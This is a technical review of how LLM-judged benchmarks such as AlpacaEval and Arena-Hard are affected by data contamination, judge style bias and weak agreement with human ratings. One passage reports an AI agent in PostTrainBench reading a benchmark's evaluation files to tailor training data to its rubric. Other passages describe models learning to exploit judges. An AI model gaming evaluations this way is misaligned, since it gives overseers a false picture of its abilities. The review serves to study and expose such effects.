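A model that resembles the judge can score higher on any prompt. A model can also score well because its training data included the benchmark's prompts or very similar ones. For ordinary tests, *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contain only the question, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the correct answer and the model can memorize it.

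AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard have no correct answers to leak, but a developer who has the prompts can create substitutes. For MT-Bench's Hawaii question, the developer could sample 16 posts, have a judge pick the best and train the model on it. The model would then also have practised the question's requirement to start every sentence with A. Its score would rise on this prompt and probably on near copies, such as a post about Bali with every sentence starting with B, but it might not rise on a request for a limerick. A developer can also train on benchmark prompts by accident, because chat logs often contain them together with some model's answers.

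A benchmark's rubric, if it has one, is the closest thing to an answer key. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten hours on one processor to train a small model for a single benchmark and banned them from using the test data. One agent, Kimi K2.5, read the evaluation files of HealthBench, the medical benchmark, and wrote training data to match its themes and rubric criteria. Such data can teach a model what the judge will credit even if it contains no test questions. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.6, studied which items a model had failed on a function-calling test and generated exercises for those failures.

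### Exact prompts, shared sources and similar tasks

What a gain means depends on how much the training data have in common with the benchmark.

| What the training data share | Example | Meaning of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | the Hawaii question with a high-scoring answer | mostly false, because it may not extend beyond these prompts and near copies |
| The source of the prompts | other Chatbot Arena conversations, for Arena-Hard | narrow, because it may hold only for requests like those users' |
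| The type of task | open-ended requests from anywhere | real if it carries over to new instructions, but unfair to models that have practised less |

The boundaries between the three cases are not sharp, because a model that practises the letter-A rule on a leaked prompt may get better at following similar rules elsewhere. In all three cases, the model may also have learned what the judge likes, and any gain from that isn't better instruction following.

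### How many prompts are in public training data

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of open models and their training data, counts a test prompt as matched when more than half of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that it shares with one training prompt. By this rule, 46.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts match prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and similar websites. The figure is 19.2% for ShareGPT and 18.3% for OpenAssistant 2, two other collections of chats.

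In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M for the prompts of three judged benchmarks, including WildBench, which consists of 1,024 tasks from real conversations.

| Benchmark | Identical prompt | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 32.5% | 51.3% | 46.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 23.7% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
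| WildBench | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The counts depend on the matching rule, as the two studies' different figures for AlpacaEval show. They also tend to be too low. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports matches in 88,625 training documents, which its developers removed, but its search could not find paraphrased or translated test items. The Tulu team tried matching by meaning and had trouble telling a paraphrase from a prompt that was merely similar.

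Newer benchmarks can be much less contaminated. Weng and colleagues compared 12,999 training prompts with five benchmarks and removed 27, none of which matched Arena-Hard v2.0. They looked only for copies of individual prompts and deliberately kept prompts of the same general type, so their result rules out little beyond copying. Program-checked benchmarks can also be contaminated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that about 15% of IFBench's items had matches in the data its developers checked. A higher IFBench score is therefore weaker support for a gain on an LLM-judged benchmark if the same training data contain items from both benchmarks.

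Finding training prompts that resemble benchmark prompts doesn't show how much they raised the score. Ichinose and colleagues removed the similarly worded prompts from the training data and retrained Llama-3.1-8B. With their best dataset, it still won 69.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, against 35.9% with the best competing dataset. The unfiltered version had reached 72.9%, but with about 250,000 training examples instead of 80,000. The WildBench score also fell, from 54.1 to 52.1, although few of its prompts had overlapped with the training data, so the smaller dataset may explain much of the decline. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate fell further, from 52.7% to 47.3%, so the overlapping prompts may also have had some effect.

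### Training on other conversations from the same website

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and companies whose models compete there can collect its users' prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Chatbot Arena's data. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

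Of the prompts that Cohere received from the website in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Including close paraphrases raises the share to 9%.

To measure how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instruction following, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. GPT-4o then judged each model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

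| Share of arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, and most of the increase came with the first 30% of arena data. Singh and colleagues conclude from the flat MMLU scores that the gain is specific to arena data and doesn't generalize. The scores don't establish that, because MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a model could become much better at following instructions without learning any more law or chemistry. The evidence would be stronger if the models had also answered open-ended prompts from another source. Fine-tuning uses answers as well as prompts, so the mixtures may also have differed in the style of the answers that the model learned to copy.

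LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes, and so provides no evidence about gains on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair for the human leaderboard, but the experiment is direct evidence that a developer can greatly raise a score on an LLM-judged benchmark by training on data from the benchmark's source.

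### Practice at the type of task

Most developers would consider it legitimate to train on the kind of task a test contains. It can still make comparisons misleading, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed with 56 models from the period before instruction data became routine in early training and shortly after. They modelled accuracy on MMLU and on the arithmetic test GSM8K as

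accuracy = r + a × max(0, log C − c) + bN

r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and a is the rate at which they rise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so b is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

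The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Before this fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards none of the three was ahead. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best accuracy at each level of computation, fell to about a sixth of its original size.

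A further experiment makes it unlikely that newer models did better because they had memorized the questions. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points because they had become better at that format.

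A developer could apply this adjustment to training rounds by giving the checkpoints from rounds 1 and 5 the same extra training on open-ended requests, then rerunning the benchmark. The result would be harder to interpret than it was for MMLU, which is supposed to measure knowledge rather than skill at multiple choice. Practice at following instructions improves the ability that an instruction-following benchmark is supposed to measure, so giving every checkpoint the same practice could erase a real difference between them. The extra training would also need example answers, and if the judge wrote them, every checkpoint would benefit from preference leakage.

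A result from *Tulu 3* is ambiguous in the same way. When its developers left WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, out of the training data, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 12.4 to 7.5. Its score on IFEval, which is checked by a program, fell only from 72.8 to 70.1. Leaked prompts are an unlikely cause, because WildChat isn't among the datasets they found to contain more than 5% of AlpacaEval's prompts. The conversations may have taught the model to handle ordinary requests. But GPT-4 wrote the answers in the part of WildChat they used, and AlpacaEval 2's standard judge is GPT-4 Turbo, so the model may also have picked up a style that the judge favours.

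*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposes releasing all the arena's data so that every developer can practise equally. Singh and colleagues instead propose measures including a limit on how many unreleased models a company may test there. Equal access would make comparisons between companies fairer, but it wouldn't show whether one company's rise from 40% to 60% came from better instruction following.

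shash42 argues in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a benchmark ends up measuring the simplest way to raise its score. On PostTrainBench, the simplest way is often to train on a stronger model's outputs. This is a shortcut if the aim is to measure an agent's ability to do AI research, but the resulting model may still have learned to follow instructions. Whether a method counts as contamination therefore depends partly on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

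### Rewriting or replacing the prompts

If a score depends on leaked prompts, it should fall on new prompts of the same kind and difficulty. There appears to be no published test of this from 2025 or 2026 for AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard with the judge held fixed. Arena-Hard v2.0 has new prompts, but it also has new baselines and judges, so comparing its scores with the first version's doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

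The closest test uses programs instead of a judge. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) presents IFEval++, which adds variants of each IFEval prompt and gives credit only if a model passes all ten versions. The best model's score fell from 92.1 to 71.0, and the weakest model's from 58.0 to 22.2. These drops don't measure contamination, because a model that passed each version independently 96.6% of the time would pass all ten only about 71% of the time. When models had to pass four versions that differed only in phrasing, the best model still scored 88.9, so it depended little on the exact wording of the original prompts. The weakest model fell to 41.4 on the same measure, which could reflect either familiarity with the original wording or general unreliability.

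*Silencer* (2025) replaces the prompts altogether. It uses models' scores on machine-written tests to predict their scores on a human-written one, and treats an unexpectedly high score as a sign of contamination. On mathematics, the method flagged two models, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek's outputs. On language understanding, it flagged those two plus GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same calculation would work with judged scores, but a model might do unexpectedly well on the human-written test for other reasons, such as being better at the kind of question people ask.

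### How a leak affects individual prompts

Within a single benchmark, leakage should appear as differential item functioning (DIF) that favours the model trained on the exposed prompts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar early check. Its developers measured how much of each test item consisted of long word sequences also found in the training data, then compared scores on items with less than 20% overlap to scores on items with at least 80%.

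Suppose a model wins 40% of its AlpacaEval comparisons in round 1, both on the 314 prompts with similar wording in LMSYS-Chat-1M and on the other 491. That dataset is added to the model's training data before round 5, when the model wins 70% on the matched prompts and 44% on the rest, or 54% overall. If the gain on the unmatched prompts shows how much the model would have improved on all prompts without contamination, better instruction following explains only about 4 points of the 14-point rise. The odds of winning have grown 3.5-fold on the matched prompts and 1.18-fold on the rest. The ratio of these two increases is about 3, and its natural log, γ, is about 1.1.

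This pattern could also arise without a leak. Prompts that appear in chat logs are probably more typical of what people ask, so a model that improved mainly on typical requests would show the same pattern. The developer could check by repeating the training without the matched prompts. If the model still gained more on those prompts than on the others, leakage wouldn't be the explanation.

A real leak can also leave no such pattern. If every prompt leaked and the model gained equally on all of them, the gain would look exactly like higher ability. This is a realistic concern for AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, whose prompts have been public for years. Even a partial leak can mislead methods that assume most items are fair. More than half of MT-Bench's prompts have close matches in LMSYS-Chat-1M alone, so that assumption may not hold.

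Undetected paraphrases weaken the pattern. If 100 of the 491 apparently clean prompts had leaked as translations and the model won 70% of those too, the odds ratio would fall from about 3 to 2.4. The pattern also disappears if the benefit spreads to clean prompts. A model trained on high-scoring answers to leaked prompts may learn a style that the judge rewards on every prompt, and training on the benchmark's source or type of task may help with leaked and clean prompts alike.

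If the prompts were already in the pre-training data, the models from rounds 1 and 5 were both trained on them, and a comparison between the rounds may show no differential item functioning (DIF). Both scores are then too high, but the difference between them can still be accurate, as long as later training hasn't made the model better at using the memorized material.

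## Do judged gains agree with human ratings and checkable tests?

The best evidence for trusting judged scores is that they rank models much as people do. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The rank correlation was 0.94 for AlpacaEval's raw win rate and 0.98 for its length-controlled win rate. Li and colleagues reported 98.6% agreement between the Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena rankings.

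Later comparisons found weaker agreement. On nine models, *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports correlations of 0.82 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.86 for Arena-Hard. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, used 23 models and found 0.75 and 0.91, respectively. They suggest that the stronger models in their set are harder to rank. But AlpacaEval also misordered some models that were far apart in the arena. Gemma 2 9B, which was 74th there, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.9%, while Llama 3.1 405B, which was 22nd, had 39.2%. Developers had also spent another year optimizing for AlpacaEval by then, and the correlations can't show how much that contributed.

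### How an accurate ranking can include a false gain

Even a correlation of 0.98 between judge and human win rates across models is weak evidence that the two would agree on a gain within one model's training. For example, a judge and human raters could give five models nearly the same win rates, but disagree about how much model C improved after its developer trained it against the judge for five rounds.

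| Model | Win rate from the judge | Win rate from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 10% |
| B | 24% | 25% |
| C | 40% | 40% |
| D | 66% | 65% |
| E | 81% | 80% |
| C after five rounds | 60% | 37% |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the original five models, ρ is 1. When the trained checkpoint joins them, the only disagreement is over which version of C is better, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.94. The judge reports a gain of 20 points where people see a loss of 3, and the correlation still looks excellent.

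Misranking one model lowers ρ less when the set of models is larger. If the judge ranked 38 models perfectly except for one checkpoint that it placed ten positions too high, ρ would still be 0.988.

Models on a leaderboard differ in size, age and maker, and a judge can detect the resulting differences in quality even if it is biased toward some style. Models from two rounds of the same training run differ much less in quality, so the bias can account for more of the gap between their scores. To check a gain, a developer needs people to compare answers from before and after training.

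### Style in human votes

Human votes also depend on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to Chatbot Arena's Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalized. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

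Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the other three exceeded 0.031. One extra unit on the normalized length scale would raise an even chance of winning to 56%. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

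LMSYS warns that this analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, so the adjustment can remove credit for quality. AlpacaEval's length correction can do the same. But the unadjusted votes aren't neutral either. If training makes a model's answers longer, and both the judge and the voters like longer answers, the model will rise on both leaderboards even if it follows instructions no better than before.

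On some tasks, people also disagree too much for a small set of ratings to show whether a judged gain matches human opinion. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, estimate that the correlation between human raters' scores for emotional-support conversations is at most about 0.45.

### When two measures agree because they share a method

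Psychometricians look for two kinds of evidence that a test measures the trait it is meant to measure. Convergent evidence is a high correlation with other measures of that trait, and discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of different traits. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske combined the two in the multitrait–multimethod matrix, which requires at least two traits and at least two ways of measuring each.

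For a benchmark, the traits could be instruction following and factual accuracy. An LLM judge could rate both, and a program and an answer key could provide the second measure of each. Here is such a matrix with invented correlations:

| | Instruction following, judge | Accuracy, judge | Instruction following, program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, judge | 0.93 | | |
| Instruction following, program | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
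| Accuracy, answer key | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The judge's ratings of instruction following correlate at 0.50 with the program's results, which is some evidence that both measure the same trait. But the judge's instruction-following ratings correlate at 0.93 with its accuracy ratings. The instruction-following ratings depend more on the judge than on how well the answer follows instructions, perhaps because the judge forms one general impression of each answer.

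A second LLM judge would not help much in checking these gains. Agreement of 0.95 between the two judges could mean that both measure instruction following, or that both give higher scores to tidy formatting. Similarly, two depression questionnaires can agree because the same patients exaggerate on both. An interview is a better check because it uses a different method.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations that resemble part of such a matrix. It compares four benchmarks on eight leading models. LiveBench and HELM score answers against known correct ones, while Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena collect preferences.

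| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Benchmarks that share a method agree best, but they also tend to measure similar traits, so the table can't show whether the method or the traits explain the agreement. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9.

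### SOS-Bench

The same paper introduced SOS-Bench, short for Substance Outweighs Style, to test whether judged gains appear on measures with correct answers. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, totaling 152,380 test items, and reports separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The instruction-following score comes from only about 740 items in IFEval and part of LiveBench.

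Feuer and colleagues took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each fine-tuned on a different set of example answers, and gave all three the same preference training using direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives each version's scores before and after DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | Safety | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
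| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The Magpie model's Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while its instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points. Each instruction-following score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true change could be a small loss or a gain of several points. The knowledge losses are small, but most are statistically significant. Of the three models, the Magpie model had the highest Arena-Hard score and the lowest instruction-following score both before and after DPO.

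The paper's abstract concludes that judges' preferences do not correlate with the three concrete measures. The table is less clear-cut, because the model with the largest judged gain also improved most in instruction following, and the one with the smallest judged gain got worse. The pattern was reversed in a second experiment, which tried five preference-training methods on the UltraChat model. The method with the highest Arena-Hard score (15.7) had the lowest instruction-following score (38.6), and the two with the lowest Arena-Hard scores had the highest instruction-following scores (42.4 and 42.9). All these differences are close to the margin of error. Still, the data show that a large judged gain can come with little or no measurable gain in following checkable instructions.

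Another test suggests why. The researchers altered every answer from the Magpie model and had GPT-4o mini judge Arena-Hard again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%. Making the answers as concise as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The edits weren't equal in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a changed fact affects only one sentence. Still, a model trained against this judge would gain more by fixing its tone than by fixing a factual error.

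### How much of a verdict the judge's own criteria explain

If a judge has explicit criteria, its ratings on them should largely account for its overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard. They told each judge to compare two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, to consider how much each criterion mattered for the topic, and then to give an overall verdict. They then fitted

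overall = β₀ + β₁(correctness) + β₂(completeness) + β₃(safety) + β₄(conciseness) + β₅(style) + ε

The residual, ε, is the part of the verdict that the five ratings don't explain. Adding squares and products of the ratings to the formula explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more.

| Judge | Unexplained share of the variation in verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
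| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

On average, about 55% of the variation was unexplained. Some of it may be legitimate, because the instructions invited judges to weight the criteria by topic. A formula with one set of weights can't fit a judge that gives the most weight to correctness in code and to style in poems. The result therefore doesn't establish that over half of each verdict is arbitrary. The judges were also older or fairly small models.

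The paper also found that the criteria were hard to tell apart, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs, similar to the 0.93 in the invented matrix. When the researchers converted the raw verdicts into Arena-Hard's final scores, the unexplained share almost disappeared. Combining hundreds of verdicts averages out random variation but keeps any preference the judge applies to every prompt, so a stable final ranking is not evidence that the judge distinguishes correctness from style.

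An overall score can also hide a loss on one trait. Huang and colleagues had a language model rate emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average rating fell by only 0.32 points, but the rating for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44. A single instruction to listen instead of solving the problem more than reversed that drop.

### Program-checked instruction following

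A program can also check whether a response follows explicit instructions, and its results don't depend on a judge's preferences. IFEval, from 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, such as a maximum number of sentences. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The paper also reports scores on the LLM-judged AlpacaEval 2 for successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, so readers can follow one model on both kinds of test.

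| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| After DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| After further training rewarded by programs | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |

DPO raised all three scores, so at least part of this model's judged gain came with better instruction following. Gains on IFEval from preference training are often smaller. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), four methods raised Llama 3 8B from 32.4% to between 33.8% and 35.1%. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), seven methods raised another model from 52.7% to between 53.5% and 57.3%. Choosing the version with the best judged score can also mean weaker results on other tests. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the DPO setting with the highest AlpacaEval win rate did 1.5% worse on a set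 of standard tests than the paper's own method.

In the last row of the Tulu table, the judged score and the checked scores moved in opposite directions. The judged score reflected a real problem that the programs didn't detect. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a question about how a flower shop should price its plants, which required the answer to include certain keywords, highlight several passages and run to at least 972 words. The model kept repeating the highlighted keywords and never solved the problem. When GPT-4.1 rated how well answers did the main task, ignoring the added constraints, it gave higher ratings to the model from before the program-rewarded training.

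A program that checks only whether every sentence of a Hawaii post starts with A would accept 300 words of nonsense that met the rule. The researchers therefore tried a combined reward, in which a general reward model added a bonus or penalty when an answer met a constraint. The resulting model scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, so it kept most of the judged score but lost much of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

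Developers can overfit checkable tests too. By 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with only 2 billion parameters, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting on IFEval's 25 constraint types, although IFBench's constraints are also deliberately harder. IFEval also shows why a correlation across models doesn't validate a gain within one model. Across the 23 models Liu and colleagues compared, IFEval with its more lenient grading matched the human ranking better than any judged benchmark did. Yet training on IFEval-style constraints raised an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's IFEval score to 92.2, the same score Liu and colleagues list for Llama 3.3 70B, while its AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points.

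Nemotron 3 Ultra's steep gains on IFBench suggest that developers are now optimizing for that test too. Newer tests cover more of what users ask for. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on an answer's content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer. It also releases training data and the software that generates the data. These will help developers improve their models, but they will also make a high LIFT score weaker evidence of general skill.

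### Real gains that the judge can't measure

The clearest case of LLM judges producing improvements that people confirm comes from research on search engines. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), Clarke and Dietz took systems entered in a public search competition and reordered each system's results using relevance labels from Umbrela, an LLM judge. The reordered results consistently scored higher than the originals when scored with human assessors' labels.

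They then scored the reordered results with the same Umbrela labels, using NDCG, which is 1 when a system ranks documents in the best possible order, from most to least relevant. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels. Kendall's tau, which measures how well the judge's ranking of the systems agrees with the human ranking, dropped to 0.63.

A judge can improve a system and then fail to evaluate it. Suppose people would agree with 70% of the documents that a judge labels relevant. A search system initially returns ten documents, five of which are relevant. It then uses the judge to choose ten documents, and seven of them are relevant. The system has really improved, but the judge scores it ten out of ten. Another system that uses the judge in the same way might return six or eight relevant documents and would also score ten, so the judge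 can't distinguish between the two systems.

*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) calls the wider process a co-adaptation spiral. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't use it, and developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. The original validation doesn't apply to these new systems, but the leaderboard still relies on it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an extreme version with a question-answering system modified to suit its judge. The system reached near-perfect scores when it had, or could predict, the judge's instructions or the list of facts a good answer should contain.

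Preference training on judged pairs can work the same way. The first rounds may teach a model to write answers that both the judge and people rate more highly, as DPO seems to have done for Tulu. Once nearly every answer scores well with the judge, further gains depend more on the judge's mistakes. The search results are also a favourable case for the judge, because reordering documents can't produce new text that exploits it, whereas the model that misled gpt-oss-120b learned to write such text.

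Dietz recommends checking the judge against new human judgments in every development cycle. Developers can build other safeguards, such as panels of judges and varied instructions, into their systems and optimize against them. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that judges from different model families still share much of their training data. On this argument, human judgment is the only signal that developers can't turn into a reusable component. But they can come close by training a reward model on past human ratings. New human ratings of the current system's answers protect against this because they didn't exist when the system was trained.

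## Item-level bias studies of AI benchmarks

New human ratings can show that a gain in the total score is false, but not which prompts produced it. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis examines items one at a time, and several teams applied it to AI benchmarks in 2026. They mostly studied tests with right and wrong answers, and they grouped models by family, language or developer.

### Near-ties between model families

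In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested whether a model that leads another by at most one percentage point still leads when the benchmark's questions change. They used thousands of models' published answers to five benchmarks: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They sorted the models by name into five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

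Their statistical model is

logit P = u_im + b_i + δ_if

P is the probability that model m answers item i correctly, b_i is the item's easiness, and u_im is the part that the model's abilities explain. The item-by-family effect, δ_if, is how much easier the item is for family f than b_i and u_im predict. An item's five effects add up to zero, and its DIF score is the largest effect minus the smallest. If the largest is +0.5, for Qwen, and the smallest is −0.3, for Llama, the score is 0.8, and a Qwen model's odds of answering the item correctly are about 2.2 times those of an equally able Llama model.

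Zheng and Yang estimated u without using the family names. They also allowed for many abilities instead of one, using the smallest number of abilities that predicted held-out answers about as well as the best-performing number did. They chose 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

To build a low-DIF version of each benchmark, they grouped the items by subject or task and divided each group into cells by easiness, with up to four levels. They kept the half of each cell's items with the lowest DIF scores and gave those items more weight, so that the cell counted as much as before. They repeated the estimation and selection three times, as in purification. The models used to select items came from different uploaders than the models ranked with them, so no model's answers affected which items were used to rank it.

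Halving any test will reverse some close rankings, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subtests, each with the same number of items from every cell, and used the median result for comparison. They defined a near-tie as a pair of models from different families and uploaders whose full scores differed by at most one point.

| Benchmark | Items | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
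|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings barely changed. Kendall's tau between the full and low-DIF rankings was 0.90 to 0.95, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed places. But on MMLU-Pro, the share of near-tied pairs that reversed was close to the half expected by chance, so their order on the full test barely predicted their order on the low-DIF items.

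Family bias explains only part of the increase in reversals. On the same four benchmarks, near-tied pairs of models from the same family also switched order about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, perhaps because the low-DIF items draw on a somewhat different mix of skills. Pairs from different families switched order a further 6.7 to 18.0 points more often, and only this further increase can be attributed to family. No family gained from the low-DIF selection on every benchmark.

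The same-family pairs are closer to a developer's choice between two checkpoints. Even random halves of these long tests reversed the order of 10% to 32% of same-family near-ties. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are much shorter, so a one-point lead on either probably depends at least as much on which prompts the benchmark includes.

### The null result on WinoGrande

On WinoGrande, scoring models on low-DIF items reversed no more near-ties than scoring them on random items. WinoGrande is by far the shortest of the five tests, so a one-point lead amounts to only about 13 questions, and dropping half of the items at random reversed a third of the near-ties. With this much noise, a family effect has to be larger to be detectable.

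That explanation is incomplete, because reversals could still have risen towards 50%. WinoGrande also had item-by-family effects. When Zheng and Yang estimated them separately in two groups of uploaders, the estimates had a typical correlation of 0.47, the median for the five benchmarks. Effects in opposite directions may have cancelled in the total score, but the paper doesn't establish a cause. The result also depended on which models were included, since leaving out the Mistral family produced a significant excess of 6.4 points. WinoGrande is at least evidence that stable DIF on individual items need not change a ranking.

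### Languages, architectures and developers

Three other studies used different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared translations of two tests with the English originals. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compared model architectures. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared developers on HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse.

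| Grouping variable | Benchmark | Comparison | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | MGSM (arithmetic) | ten languages with English | 48.3% on average |
| Language | Global MMLU | six languages with English | 31.8% on average |
| Architecture | MMLU | Mixtral with Llama | 42.9% |
| Architecture | MMLU | Solar with Llama | 44.9% |
| Architecture | MMLU | Yi with Llama | 30.2% |
| Developer | HarmBench | OpenAI with Anthropic | 3.3% (13 of 398) |
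| Access | HarmBench | closed with open-weight models | none |

The percentages aren't comparable, because each study had its own rule for flagging an item. Dhar and colleagues used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages, and tested only the rest. If the anchors have no DIF, the flagged shares of all items are about 36% and 24%. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 in log odds, enough to lower a 50% chance of success to 24%. On Global MMLU, Swahili had the highest share of tested items flagged, at 69%.

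In the language study, the same hundred or so small models answered every version of the questions. Across training rounds, the models change while the questions stay the same, so the study is a better analogy for changing a benchmark's judge or its instructions than for training.

The MMLU study used the Mantel–Haenszel method with ten ability levels and counted items with intermediate or large differential item functioning (DIF). Maeda and Lu found that about 6% of items on school tests had intermediate or large DIF between boys and girls. Model families evidently differ far more than boys and girls do in which items are hard for them. But the leaderboard's many near-duplicate models inflate statistical significance, which partly determines how an item is classified.

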